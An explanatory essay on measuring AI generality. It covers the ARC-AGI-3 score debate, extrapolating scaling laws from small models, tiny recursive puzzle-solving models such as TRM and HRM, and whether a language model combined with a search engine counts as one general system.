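These scales are more useful for measuring generality than a single total score, because they show how demanding a task can be before a system fails. They are less useful for testing whether a system can learn something new over several hours, because the questions came mainly from written tests. The ratings also depend on a language model's judgement of what each question requires, although people checked a sample.

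### Did a near-perfect score mean that AGI had arrived?

In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *GPT-6 Astra* that its new model had reached the ceiling of ARC-AGI-3 with a score of 99.9%. The model used an adapter that preserved its hidden reasoning between moves to get this score. Under the standard conditions, it scored 62.7%. The announcement set off an argument about whether AGI had arrived.

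Many reports made the improvement look larger than it was by comparing the 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard conditions. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledged that the site's launch coverage had made this comparison without explaining that the conditions differed. The fair comparison is between 7.8% and 62.7%, which is still an eightfold increase in two months.

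People who said yes had a reasonable case. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and it built ARC-AGI-3 to measure the remaining gap. The April paper said an AI would beat the benchmark by matching human efficiency on games it had not seen before. With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

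ARC Prize agreed that Astra had surpassed human efficiency on the test, and called this a major milestone, but it did not call the model AGI. It gave these reasons:

- It had stated when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not be proof of AGI.
- The games have a narrow format, fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.
- It believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the standard conditions too.

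The second reason is the most convincing, because the definition refers to any skill a human can acquire and the test covers only one kind. Someone who learns unfamiliar computer games quickly may still be unable to run a business or comfort a friend. A very low score was therefore good evidence that a model was not an AGI, but a very high score is much weaker evidence that it is one.

The third reason is more debatable, since people remember their own reasoning from one move to the next. It also became less important within months, because Fable 5.2 reached 81.2% without the adapter.

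Critics could still accuse the Foundation of moving the goalposts, because it responds to each success by designing a harder test. Chollet offered a stopping point in December 2024, after OpenAI announced o3. He said AGI would have arrived when it was no longer possible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. This is a fair standard, although it depends on how hard people look for such tasks.

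According to Faisal, the Foundation plans to release its next test, ARC-AGI-4, in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas. Many people would also find such tasks difficult, so a model could fail the test and still be as general as an ordinary person.

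## Do results from small models hold for large ones?

Tests like ARC-AGI-3 measure systems that already exist, but developers often have to judge a method when they have tried it only in a small model and a full-sized one would cost millions of dollars to train. Small experiments predict fairly well how much better a larger version of the same model will be at predicting text. They are much less reliable for choosing between two designs or predicting when a model will be able to do a particular task.

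### Fitting a curve to small runs

Researchers train several small models in the same way, with increasing amounts of computing power, and record each model's error. For a language model, the error is usually a measure of how badly it predicts the next piece of text. The results often lie close to a curve of this form:

error = a × C^(−b)

Here C is computing power, a sets the overall level of the error, and b determines how fast it falls. Taking logarithms gives log(error) = log a − b log C, which is a straight line. Researchers can plot the logarithms, fit a line to the small runs, and extend it to a larger run they haven't done yet. Many versions of the formula add a constant, because even a perfect model couldn't predict every word.

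Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) popularized this method with *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, which found that some trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final error from models that used at most a ten-thousandth as much computing power, according to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* counts the regularity of these trends among the few informative inputs to AI forecasts.

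Comparing two methods is harder because their curves can cross. Suppose method A has an error of 0.5 × C^(−0.10) and method B has an error of 0.8 × C^(−0.15).

| Computing power (C) | Error of A | Error of B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| 1,000 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.13 | 0.10 |

The errors are equal when C^0.05 = 0.8 ÷ 0.5 = 1.6, so C = 1.6²⁰, or about 12,000. A researcher who tested both methods only at C = 100 would choose A, the wrong choice for a large model. Testing them at C = 1,000 as well would suggest that B might overtake A, because B's error falls by 29% between the two sizes and A's by only 21%.

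Even then, it would be hard to tell where the curves cross. If the measurement of B at 1,000 came out 5% too high, a line through B's two points would put the crossing near 410,000 instead of 12,000. Researchers therefore need to test several sizes and repeat the runs. A small experiment that reports only one size gives no information about the slope.

### Improvements that don't carry over

Researchers have proposed hundreds of changes to the transformer, usually testing them on fairly small models. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) tried many of these changes in one shared codebase. Most made no meaningful difference. Those that helped were mostly minor or had been developed in the same codebase. The study showed that an improvement can disappear before anyone makes the model bigger, though it wasn't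 mainly a test of size.

In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022) compared ten model designs at sizes from 15 million to 40 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. The best design changed with size. The ordinary transformer was not always the best, but it improved the most reliably as it grew.

More recent work suggests that some of the most important advances barely improve small models. An earlier estimate was that better algorithms had made training language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) removed key innovations from small models one at a time and found that these explained less than a factor of 10. They estimated that other innovations contributed less than another factor of 10.

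Most of the missing gain came from replacing LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one word at a time, with transformers. Their curves had different slopes, so the transformer's advantage grew with computing power. Gundlach and colleagues could explain a gain of 6,930 times only by extrapolating the curves, but the difference in slopes is a real case of the pattern in the example above. Richard Sutton's bitter lesson describes the same pattern for hand-built knowledge and general methods.

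### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

A smooth fall in error doesn't always produce smooth progress on a task. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability "emergent" if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. In one of its examples, versions of GPT-3 with fewer than about 13 billion parameters got almost no arithmetic problems right, but scores rose sharply from that size onward. If many abilities behave like this, a toy's failure at a task is weak evidence that a larger version would fail too.

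Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jumps often come from the scoring. Suppose a task has a ten-digit answer and gives credit only if every digit is right. A model that gets each digit right half the time, independently of the others, gets the whole answer right about 0.1% of the time. At 80% per digit it scores about 11%, and at 95% about 60%. The model's accuracy per digit can therefore improve steadily while its score stays near zero and then rises sharply.

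"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" reports that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in a large collection of tests appeared under just two all-or-nothing scoring rules. When GPT-3 models were given partial credit for arithmetic, their scores improved much more smoothly with size.

This convincingly explains many of the jumps and gives researchers a practical way to look for progress in a small model. The jumps still matter because some uses, such as a bank's calculations, need fully correct answers. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) also argues that on some tasks, models do no better than guessing until their prediction error falls below a threshold, even with smoother scoring.

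Predicting scores on particular tasks remains difficult. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reviewed existing data and found that task performance followed a simple, predictable trend in only 39% of cases. Apparently harmless changes to an experiment could completely change the trend. Someone who can forecast how well next year's model will predict text may still not know whether it can do a given task.

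In *Nested Shared-Operator Recursion on ARC-AGI-1* (October 2026), Neri, Gaeta and colleagues added an extra level of repeated processing to three small puzzle-solving models. They used a single graphics chip and far less training than the original developers had used. All versions solved almost no puzzles, so all-or-nothing scoring revealed little about whether the extra level helped. It didn't consistently improve finer measures either, such as the proportion of correct cells, and the team left the question open.

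### Very small models on ARC

Some small models do surprisingly well on ARC's coloured-grid puzzles. Four of these models have attracted particular attention:

| Model | Parameters in the network | ARC-AGI-1, public evaluation set | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | 76,000 | 20% | 4% |
| Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) | 7 million | 45% | 8% |
| Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) | 27 million | 40% | 5% |
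| Cognizant's model | 75 million | 76% | 17% |

When TRM appeared in October 2025, it beat Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general language model that scored 37% on the first set of puzzles and 5% on the second. Small models also do much better than large ones on some other puzzles. *Generative Recursive Reasoning* (2026) reports that every large reasoning model tested, including one with 671 billion parameters, scored 0% on Sudoku-Extreme, a collection of very hard Sudokus. TRM solves 87% of them. An ordinary Sudoku program solves them all, so TRM's score is impressive for a learning method but weak evidence of generality.

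All four models score between four and eight times lower on the second set. In *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues (2026) surveyed 82 approaches and found that scores typically fell by a factor of two to three. They took this as a sign of a fundamental limit on combining rules. Large models such as GPT-6.2 have since overcome it, but the small ones have not.

### How the Tiny Recursive Model works

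Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, built TRM around one tiny network that improves its own answer again and again. The network works with three tables of numbers. One represents the question (x), another the current answer (y), and the last is a scratchpad (z) for intermediate work. For a Sudoku, the process goes like this:

1. The network reads the question, answer and scratchpad, and rewrites the scratchpad. It does this six times.
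2. The same network reads the answer and scratchpad without the question, and rewrites the answer. The missing question tells it which of the two jobs to do.
3. It goes through steps 1 and 2 three times in all.
4. A final layer turns the answer into a grid. During training, the program compares this grid with the correct solution and adjusts the network.
5. The network keeps its answer and scratchpad and starts again from step 1, for up to 16 attempts.

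This adds up to 7 × 3 × 16 = 336 uses of the network. The network has two layers, so the calculation is as deep as one pass through a 672-layer network, but it needs just 5 million parameters for Sudoku. Training computes corrections only for the last of the three rounds in each attempt, which saves a lot of memory. The network also learns to predict whether its answer is right, so that training can move on to another puzzle early.

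Jolicoeur-Martineau trained the model on 1,000 Sudokus, each shuffled in 1,000 ways that kept it valid, and tested it on about 423,000 others. Several ablations show which parts of the design mattered:

| Version | Sudokus solved |
|---|---|
| TRM | 87.4% |
| Separate networks for the scratchpad and the answer | 82.4% |
| Four layers, with fewer repetitions | 79.5% |
| One table instead of a separate answer and scratchpad | 71.9% |
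| Corrections only for the last steps of a round, as in HRM | 56.5% |

The four-layer network has twice as many parameters but does worse. Jolicoeur-Martineau suspects that a bigger network memorises such a small set of puzzles instead of learning the rules, though no theory yet supports this. Enlarging TRM might therefore make it worse unless its developers also find more data.

The best design also depends on the puzzle. The version that solved 87.4% of the Sudokus solved none of the mazes in another test. A version that connects the cells differently solved 85.3% of those mazes and also produced the ARC results.

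Separate tables for the answer and the scratchpad turned out not to be essential. In *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026) used a single table in which some numbers change quickly and others slowly, and read the answer only from the slow ones. Their model solved about 92% of the Sudokus at its best, 50.0% of ARC-AGI-1 and 8.3% of ARC-AGI-2. Without the slow averaging, it learned its training puzzles almost perfectly but solved only 55% of new Sudokus. With either one table or two, it seems important that rough work can't affect the answer too quickly.

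### What ARC Prize found inside HRM

TRM is a simplified version of HRM, which the Singapore company Sapient released in June 2025. HRM has two networks, a fast one for detailed work and a slow one for planning, and its makers compared this arrangement to the brain. HRM counts as a toy version of strong AI because *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025) presented it as a step towards a framework capable of "universal computation".

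In August 2025, ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* tested that explanation. HRM scored 32% on hidden ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, lower than on the public ones but still impressive for its size, and 2% on ARC-AGI-2. The team then replaced or removed parts of the system:

- **The two networks.** An ordinary transformer of the same size, in the same training set-up, came within about 5 percentage points of HRM, although nobody had tuned it. HRM also used more computing power, which may explain part of the gap.
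- **The outer loop.** HRM feeds its answer back into itself for another attempt. Allowing a second attempt raised the score by 13 points, and going from one attempt to eight doubled it.
- **The other training puzzles.** HRM normally learns from 960 puzzles. When the team used only the examples from the 400 evaluation puzzles, the score fell from 41% to 31%.
- **Altered copies.** Rotating, reflecting and recolouring the puzzles helped a lot, but 300 copies of each worked almost as well as the 1,000 that Sapient used.

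ARC Prize attributed most of HRM's performance to the outer loop and to training on the examples from the test puzzles. The division between a planner and a worker, which had made HRM famous, contributed little.

Later work mostly supports this. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) found that ordinary transformers with a loop also corrected their mistakes steadily over 16 steps, while models without a loop kept making more than 30 errors per puzzle. But the loop may matter more during training than when the model is answering. ARC Prize found that training with repeated attempts raised the score by more than 15 points, even when the model then had only one attempt at each puzzle.

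Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues saw something similar in a published copy of TRM (*Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, 2025). The model solved 38.25% of the puzzles after its first step and 40.5% after all its steps. Another 10.75 points came from voting, in which the model attempts 1,000 altered copies of each puzzle and submits the most common answer.

### Puzzles with labels

When HRM and TRM solve a puzzle, their only inputs are the new grid and a label for the puzzle, whereas a person would also see the puzzle's examples. During training, they learn a list of 512 numbers for each label, which has to capture the puzzle's rule. This isn't cheating, because the training data includes the examples from the evaluation puzzles but not the test answers. However, a trained model can't be used on a puzzle whose label wasn't in its training data.

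Roye-Azar and colleagues found that TRM solved 40% of the puzzles when these labels were correct and none when they were blank or replaced with random wrong ones. They suggest that each label retrieves something like a small stored program, which the network then runs, but they didn't look inside the network to check.

The labels also make "7 million parameters" a misleading description of TRM's size. Neri and colleagues counted 6.8 million parameters in the network and another 449 million in the table of labels, which has an entry for every altered copy of every puzzle. HRM's table is about the same size. Even with their tables, both models are far smaller than the leading language models.

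The method behind HRM and TRM generalises to new puzzles, but the trained systems do not. ARC Prize's run on the hidden puzzles is good evidence for this, because ARC Prize trained HRM from scratch on examples that Sapient had never seen. Training and answering took about nine hours for 100 puzzles and cost $148.50, whereas a person would not need this training.

### Solving a puzzle by compressing it

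CompressARC goes further and learns only from the puzzle it is solving. In *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, Liao and Gu (2025) started from AIXI's preference for short programs. They looked for the shortest program that would print all the grids in a puzzle, with any grid allowed in place of the missing answer. If the examples follow a simple rule, the shortest program should also use that rule to fill in the answer.

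Nobody can search through all short programs, so Liao and Gu used a small neural network. For each puzzle, they start the network with random settings and train it to reproduce the known grids. Training reduces the sum of two quantities: the information the network needs as input and the information needed to correct its mistakes.

In one puzzle, the solver has to colour the boxes of a grid according to their position, with a different colour for each side. CompressARC's guesses improved in stages:

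- After 50 steps, it copied the light blue lines between the boxes.
- After 150, it gave neighbouring cells similar colours.
- After 200, it let the blue lines cut off the areas of colour.
- After 350, it gave the boxes on each side the right colour, but was still confused about the middle.
- By 1,500, it usually got everything right.

Liao and Gu could find the rule in the information the network kept, which included the positions of the lines and a table matching directions to colours.

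CompressARC solved 20% of the evaluation puzzles, at about 20 minutes each, and 34.75% of the training puzzles. Some summaries, including *ARC Prize 2025*, combine these into "20–34%", but the evaluation figure is the better guide because Liao and Gu used the training puzzles to improve their design.

Liao and Gu built the network to treat rotated, reflected and recoloured puzzles alike, and gave it special operations for tasks such as moving a shape by one cell. A standard image network, also trained on one puzzle at a time, solved only 0.75% of them. The two networks differed in both design and training goal, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the success came from compression. Liao and Gu hope the method will help in other fields with little data, such as drug discovery, but they tested it only on ARC.

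### A model made for grids

Cognizant, an information technology company, did much better with a model made specifically for ARC. Its *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) explains that the company originally wanted a program to guide an evolutionary search for answers. That didn't work as well as hoped, but the small transformer that generated candidate answers proved more useful.

The transformer's vocabulary has 14 symbols, ten for colours and four for marking the structure of the grids. Every cell also carries its row, column and grid number, so the model doesn't have to learn that a grid is two-dimensional. Training it to predict four cells ahead instead of one raised the score from about 70% to 76%. The system uses simple checks to discard impossible answers, such as grids of the wrong size, then ranks the rest by how likely they look in several rotated or recoloured versions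 of the puzzle.

The model learned from the examples in the evaluation puzzles, as HRM and TRM did, but unlike them it also sees an example when it answers, so it could at least attempt a puzzle without a label. Training and testing took just over four hours on one chip. Cognizant describes the model as a specialist, and the result is remarkable for one. But the model can't represent a sentence or a sound, so using the approach elsewhere would mean designing a new vocabulary and probably a new set of checks.

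### Have these methods worked elsewhere?

HRM and TRM have the best record outside ARC, although most of the other tests are also grid puzzles. Glass and colleagues trained each model on six kinds of pencil puzzle at once, including Sudoku and nurikabe, in which the player shades cells to form islands. TRM solved about 73% of new puzzles, and their simpler version of it solved 81%.

They also found that TRM's original code had mislabelled some of its training mazes. Rotating a maze can change which of several equally short paths counts as the official answer, but the code kept the old answer. With correct labels and some new training settings, TRM's best score on mazes rose from 85% to about 95%. TRM had improved on HRM by about as much on the same mazes, so small mistakes in the data can matter as much as a new design.

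Language is the most demanding test so far. *HRM-Text* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adapted HRM into a language model with 1 billion parameters and trained it on questions and answers for about $1,500. On DROP, a reading test that often requires arithmetic, it scored 82%. A deep transformer with three times as many parameters scored 77% after using about the same amount of computing power.

Much of HRM-Text's efficiency came from changes other than HRM's design. A standard transformer scored 41% on MMLU, a broad exam-style test. Training it to predict only the answers raised the score to 48%, letting it take in the whole question at once raised it to 53%, and replacing the transformer with HRM raised it to 61%. HRM's design therefore accounted for about 8 of the 20 points gained, still a larger role than ARC Prize had found for it on puzzles.

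Wang and colleagues also tried using one network for both jobs, as TRM does. On ARC and Sudoku, TRM had beaten HRM with far fewer parameters. As a language model with 1 billion parameters, TRM was unstable in training and scored 68% on school mathematics problems, compared with HRM's 85%. At 0.6 billion parameters, both scored 78%, but TRM needed about twice as much computing power.

The design that did better at small size seems to have done worse at large size, but the comparison has several weaknesses. The task changed along with the model size, and the researchers came from the company that makes HRM. They also gave the larger TRM fewer repetitions to keep the amount of computation similar, and they think this probably caused the instability. A fairer test would train both designs on the same task at four or five sizes and compare how each one's performance changes with size.

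## Is a language model with a search engine one system?

HRM and TRM can only use what they learned in training and the puzzle they are solving. Most commercial language models can also look things up. A user sees such a product as one system that answers questions, while an engineer sees at least three programs: a model, a search engine, and the harness that connects them. Both descriptions are accurate, so we have to judge how general the product is by what each part contributes rather than by the number of systems. In the hybrids of around 2013, the range of questions they could answer came mostly from the documents they searched, while in those of 2026 it comes mostly from the language model.

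### One question, step by step

Suppose a user asks how old the architect of the Sydney Opera House was when the building opened. A language model with search might proceed like this:

1. The harness gives the model the question and a description of the search tool. The model writes a request to search for "Sydney Opera House architect opening date".
2. The harness recognises this text as a request and sends the query to the search engine, which returns the documents that match best.
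3. The harness copies passages from those documents into the model's input, after the question. They show that Jørn Utzon designed the building and that it opened in October 1973.
4. The model still lacks a date of birth, so it requests a second search, for "Jørn Utzon born". The new passages give April 1918.
5. The model works out the difference and answers that he was 55.

The model's parameters don't change during any of this. The passages affect the answer only because they are part of the text from which the model predicts its next words.

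Search engines choose passages in two main ways. A word-matching method such as BM25 counts the words a query and a document share, and gives rare words more weight, so "Utzon" counts for more than "building". An embedding method uses a neural network to turn each text into a list of numbers, and can match texts that share no words.

Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, used the second method. They gave each passage z a probability based on how well it matched the question x:

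p(z | x) ∝ exp(d(z) · q(x))

Here q(x) and d(z) are the lists of numbers for the question and the passage. The dot means we multiply the numbers in matching positions and add the results. If q(x) is (2, 1) and two passages have the lists (1, 1) and (0, 1), their scores are 3 and 1. Since e³ is about 20.1 and e¹ is about 2.7, the first passage gets a probability of 88% and the second 12%.

The system then considers each possible answer y in the light of each passage, and takes a weighted average:

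p(y | x) = Σ p(z | x) × p(y | x, z)

If the model would give the right answer 90% of the time with the first passage and 20% with the second, its overall chance of answering correctly is 0.88 × 0.9 + 0.12 × 0.2, or about 82%. Later search agents usually put several passages into the input together instead of averaging.

### From Watson to search agents

IBM's Watson defeated two human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in January 2011. Ferrucci (2013), who led the project, recalls that his team assumed no single algorithm would be enough, so they combined many, which different researchers could develop separately.

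*Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010) explains how Watson handled the clue "He was presidentially pardoned on September 8, 1974". Watson analysed the clue, searched its stored encyclopedias, news articles and other texts, and extracted several hundred candidate answers. A quick filter kept about 100 of them, and more than 50 scoring programs then compared each one with the evidence. One passage stated that Ford pardoned Nixon on that date. A program that counted shared words scored Ford and Nixon almost equally, but another that compared the logical structure of the sentences scored Nixon higher, because the clue describes the person who received the pardon. A trained ranking program combined all the scores and estimated how likely the best answer was to be right. Watson used that estimate to decide whether to press the buzzer.

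Watson had no web access during the game. It could handle clues on almost any topic, but engineers had to adapt it to new kinds of questions. In 2008, IBM tried Watson's underlying software, DeepQA, on the plainer factual questions of TREC, a long-running evaluation of search technology, and it answered about 35% correctly. Engineers then spent a few weeks adding components from older TREC systems and retraining the ranking program on TREC questions, which raised the score above 60%. Adapting one of those older systems to *Jeopardy!* had been much less successful. PIQUANT, which four people at IBM had developed over six years, answered only 13% of the clues after four weeks of adaptation. DeepQA was therefore a fairly general method for building question-answering systems, but people had to build them.

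Lewis and colleagues replaced most of this machinery with two neural networks, one for finding passages and one for writing answers. They called the approach retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Their system searched 21 million 100-word passages from Wikipedia. They trained the two networks together on questions and answers, without labels showing which passages were useful. The same method worked for answering questions, writing *Jeopardy!* clues and checking factual claims. Each new task needed a set of examples and another round of training, but no new components.

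RAG stored much of its knowledge in its collection of passages. Lewis and colleagues listed 82 world leadership positions whose holders had changed between December 2016 and December 2018, and asked the system who held each one. With the 2016 edition of Wikipedia, it named 70% of the 2016 leaders correctly, and with the 2018 edition, 68% of the 2018 leaders. When the edition and the leaders were from different years, it named 12% or less correctly. Replacing the Wikipedia edition updated the system's facts without retraining.

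The model itself also contained knowledge. In one set of questions, RAG correctly answered 11.8% of those for which none of the passages it found contained the answer. A system that can only copy answers out of passages would have scored zero on those questions.

OpenAI's *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) was a version of GPT-3 that could search more than once. It used a text-only web browser with commands for searching Bing, following links, scrolling, finding words on a page and saving quotations. After every command, the harness gave the model a new summary of where it was, and this summary was its only memory of earlier steps. After browsing, the model wrote an answer from the question and the saved quotations.

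GPT-3 could already read and write well enough for this job, but it couldn't yet write commands in the browser's format, so Nakano and colleagues trained it on about 6,000 examples of people using the browser. They also collected about 21,500 comparisons between pairs of answers and trained a second model to predict which answer people would prefer. The best version of WebGPT wrote 64 answers to each question and submitted the one the second model rated highest. Judges preferred its answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time.

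By 2025, leading models could use an unfamiliar search tool from written instructions. In *BrowseComp-Plus*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) gave models from several companies almost the same instructions, a search tool, and 830 difficult questions about a fixed collection of 100,195 documents. When the researchers entered each question in full into the BM25 search engine, the first 100 results included only 4.7% of the documents needed to answer it. GPT-5 used the same search engine about 23 times per question, with five results each time, and found 62% of the needed documents. Since it saw roughly the same number of results, most of the improvement must have come from better queries.

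Both models answered far more questions correctly when they were given the relevant documents than when they had to search for them. GPT-4.1 answered 15% correctly when it searched with BM25, and 93% when the researchers gave it all the relevant documents. Qwen3-32B, a smaller open model, answered 83% correctly with the documents provided, but only 10% when it had to search, even with a better search engine than BM25. It searched less than once per question on average, despite instructions to use the search tool.

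Some agents from 2026 leave more of the work to the harness. The harness in *Harness-1* (Jiang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) keeps a list of documents the model has seen, a list of up to 30 it has selected, and a record of the claims it has checked. It also lists names and dates that occur in several documents, which may connect one clue to the next. The model decides what to search for, what to keep, what to check and when to stop. The model first learned from examples by GPT-5.4, then practised on questions about US company filings. Its final selections included an average of 73% of the relevant documents across eight test sets. Compared with similar agents, it did especially well on kinds of question it hadn't trained on.

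The search engine is easy to replace. *Effective Reinforcement Learning for Agentic Search by Recycling Zero-Variance Queries During Training* (2026) describes an agent whose developers trained it on a stored copy of part of the web, then connected it to live web search.

| System | How it uses search | What people must add for a new kind of task |
|---|---|---|
| Watson | Fixed sequence of searches and scoring programs | New components and a retrained ranking program |
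| RAG | One search before answering | Training examples, and perhaps a new collection of documents |
| WebGPT | Many searches through a browser | Human demonstrations and comparisons, and new commands if the task isn't answering questions |
| Search agents of 2025 and 2026 | Many searches, with queries that depend on earlier results | Often only written instructions, though smaller models may need special training |

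### Where does the system end?

In their 1998 paper *The Extended Mind*, the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that a person's mind can include objects outside the body. They imagined two people who want to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street. Otto has Alzheimer's disease, so he looks up the address in a notebook he always carries. Clark and Chalmers thought the notebook did the same job for Otto as memory did for Inga, so if we say Inga knew the address before she recalled it, we should also say Otto knew it before he opened the notebook.

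Clark and Chalmers counted only some of the things a person consults as part of the mind. Otto's notebook qualifies because he always has it with him, can use it easily and trusts it automatically. He also wrote the information down because he had accepted it earlier, although they were less sure that this was necessary. They expected the internet to fail such tests for most people, but thought some files on a person's own computer might pass.

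A language model's search engine also fails Clark and Chalmers's criteria, because the model shouldn't automatically trust the results, even if it can search at any time. WebGPT once gave a user the answer, based on a dubious source, that wishes can come true "by the power of thought". Notes that a model has written for its own later use are much more like Otto's notebook. By these criteria, a product's mind, if it has one, could include its store of notes, but web search would remain an outside source.

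According to the systems reply to Searle's Chinese room, the person, the rules and the paper are parts of one larger system, which understands Chinese even though the person does not. Searle answered that the person could memorise the rules and do all the work mentally, and would still understand no Chinese.

That dispute is about understanding. The systems reply is easier to defend when the subject is generality, because we can observe what a whole system does. A language model can write a letter about this morning's news if a search engine supplies the news, and neither could do this alone. Searle answered the systems reply by moving the rules from the room into the person's head, and he maintained that this changed nothing important. If so, it is hard to see why a component's location should matter to how general a system is, and his answer doesn't support excluding the search engine.

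In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler argued that general ability could come from a large collection of AI services, each with a limited job, rather than from a single agent. The collection could keep taking on new tasks because some of its services would develop others. In these terms, a language model with a search engine is a very small collection, with one service that finds documents and another that reads and writes.

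The LessWrong critic asked what, besides a miracle, would happen once someone had assembled millions of narrow components. Drexler's proposal partly answers this, since some of the components would be able to make more. But if engineers have to build each new service, as IBM's did for Watson, the ability to handle new tasks belongs largely to the engineers. If a language model builds them by writing programs, the collection can extend itself, but that model is no longer a narrow component. Drexler may be right that general ability doesn't require a single agent with its own long-term goals. The language models of 2026 support that idea better than they support the idea that general ability can come from narrow parts alone.

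### Search as a "capability contortion"

Hendrycks and colleagues think that counting a language model and its search engine as one system can make that system look more general than it is. They call it a "capability contortion" when a system uses a strong ability to make up for a weak one. They say search hides two weaknesses in language models. A model can't reliably recall facts already in its parameters, so it sometimes invents them, and it has no lasting memory of its own experiences that it can keep updating. They also object to developers using very long inputs, such as an entire codebase, in place of long-term memory, because these inputs take a lot of computation and stop working well when a task depends on weeks of accumulated information.

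A critic on LessWrong replied in October 2025 that, by this reasoning, chain of thought should also count as a contortion, because models that write out intermediate steps before answering use their strength in writing to make up for a weakness in logic. Yet Hendrycks and colleagues tested GPT-5 in a mode that sometimes reasons this way and counted the results. The critic complained that they had turned off external tools for the memory test without explaining why one kind of help was acceptable and the other wasn't.

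The critic also borrowed an example from Vernor Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*, which features a species of wolf-like animals that think in packs of four or five. A single animal is about as intelligent as a wolf, but a pack is as intelligent as a human. An examiner who tested the animals one at a time would miss the species' human-level intelligence. An AI made of separable parts might likewise fail a test of general intelligence if each part were tested alone.

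A model reads its chain of thought back from its input, just as it reads a retrieved passage. Counting only what happens in the model's parameters is the simplest way to draw a line between search and chain of thought, but it doesn't clearly separate them. A system can also learn retrieved facts so that it no longer has to search for them. *From Lookups to Lessons* (2026) describes a method for training a separate memory module from retrieved documents. The module adjusts the predictions of a language model that can't see the documents, bringing them closer to the predictions the same model makes when it can. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that a real long-term memory might be an added module that keeps adjusting a model's weights, so they don't object to a system just because it has separate parts.

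The amount of compute required doesn't work as a dividing line either. Long inputs take a lot of compute, but so do long chains of thought, and needing a lot of compute doesn't stop something from being a memory.

A better distinction is where the information comes from. A chain of thought contains only what the model can produce from the question and its own parameters, while a search brings in pages that people wrote. This is a good reason to turn off search when we want to know what a model has learned. But it doesn't justify removing notes the model wrote itself, which are the most obvious substitute for long-term memory.

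We could instead call something a contortion only if it fails where the real ability would succeed. Suppose a user tells an assistant on Monday that a certain client wants dates written with the day first, then on Thursday asks for a report for that client without mentioning dates. By this standard, an assistant that applies the rule succeeds, whether the rule was in its parameters or in a file, but one that finds the rule only when someone asks about date formats fails. Hendrycks and colleagues include similar tasks in their memory test. A harder version would run for months, with hundreds of rules, some of which change or conflict. If an assistant with notes and search passed that as reliably as a good human colleague, we would have little reason to say it lacked a memory.

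This standard also applies to chain of thought, which is a good substitute for quick reasoning in a mathematics exam but a poor one when someone needs an answer within half a second. Hendrycks and colleagues effectively accept this, since they measure speed separately and note that GPT-5 is often slow when it reasons at length.

There is a principled way to decide whether a combination counts as one system, but it depends on how well the combination works across many situations, and search isn't ruled out by definition. Hendrycks and colleagues are right to publish a separate score for each ability, because a search engine can make a system look as though it remembers things when it doesn't. The critic is also right that switching off a component tests only the remaining parts, not the system people use, so it is worth testing the system both with and without the component.

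### Answering the 2013 question

The LessWrong commenter who wondered about joining a natural language processing system to a modern search engine didn't specify a design. Watson is a reasonable stand-in, though it was more elaborate than most such systems and searched its own collection of documents instead of the web.

| | Watson | A leading language model with search in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Is it useful in itself? | Yes, for answering factual questions | Yes, for many kinds of work |
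| How many topics can it cover? | Almost any topic in its documents | Almost any topic in its training or on the web |
| Can it take on a new kind of task? | Only after engineers adapt it | Often, from a description in ordinary language |
| Does it learn during use? | Very little | Partly, if the harness keeps notes |
| What is left without search? | Almost nothing | A model that can still write, translate, program and reason |

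The last row shows most clearly which part makes the system general. Watson took its candidate answers from its search results, so it couldn't answer correctly if the right answer wasn't among them. It covered many topics because its documents did, and its language processing mainly turned those documents into quiz answers. Without search, a language model of 2026 would lose recent and obscure facts and would probably make more factual mistakes. But it could still do most of the same kinds of task, because it can follow a description of what the user wants.

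The system the commenter had in mind was therefore useful but narrow. It could also count as a toy version of strong AI if somebody offered it as one, because it showed on a small scale how a machine could combine language with a large store of facts. But it lacked the most important feature, a component that could take on a new kind of task without new engineering. The hybrid of 2026 has such a component. It is too broad to be a narrow system and too capable to be a toy, but it doesn't meet definitions of AGI that require dependable long-term learning.

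The commenter was right to doubt that the implementation would extend to an AGI, although the absence of AGI was weak evidence for this. The systems of 2026 keep the idea of connecting language to search, but developers replaced Watson's hand-built language processing with models that had learned from huge amounts of text, rather than extending it with more scoring programs.

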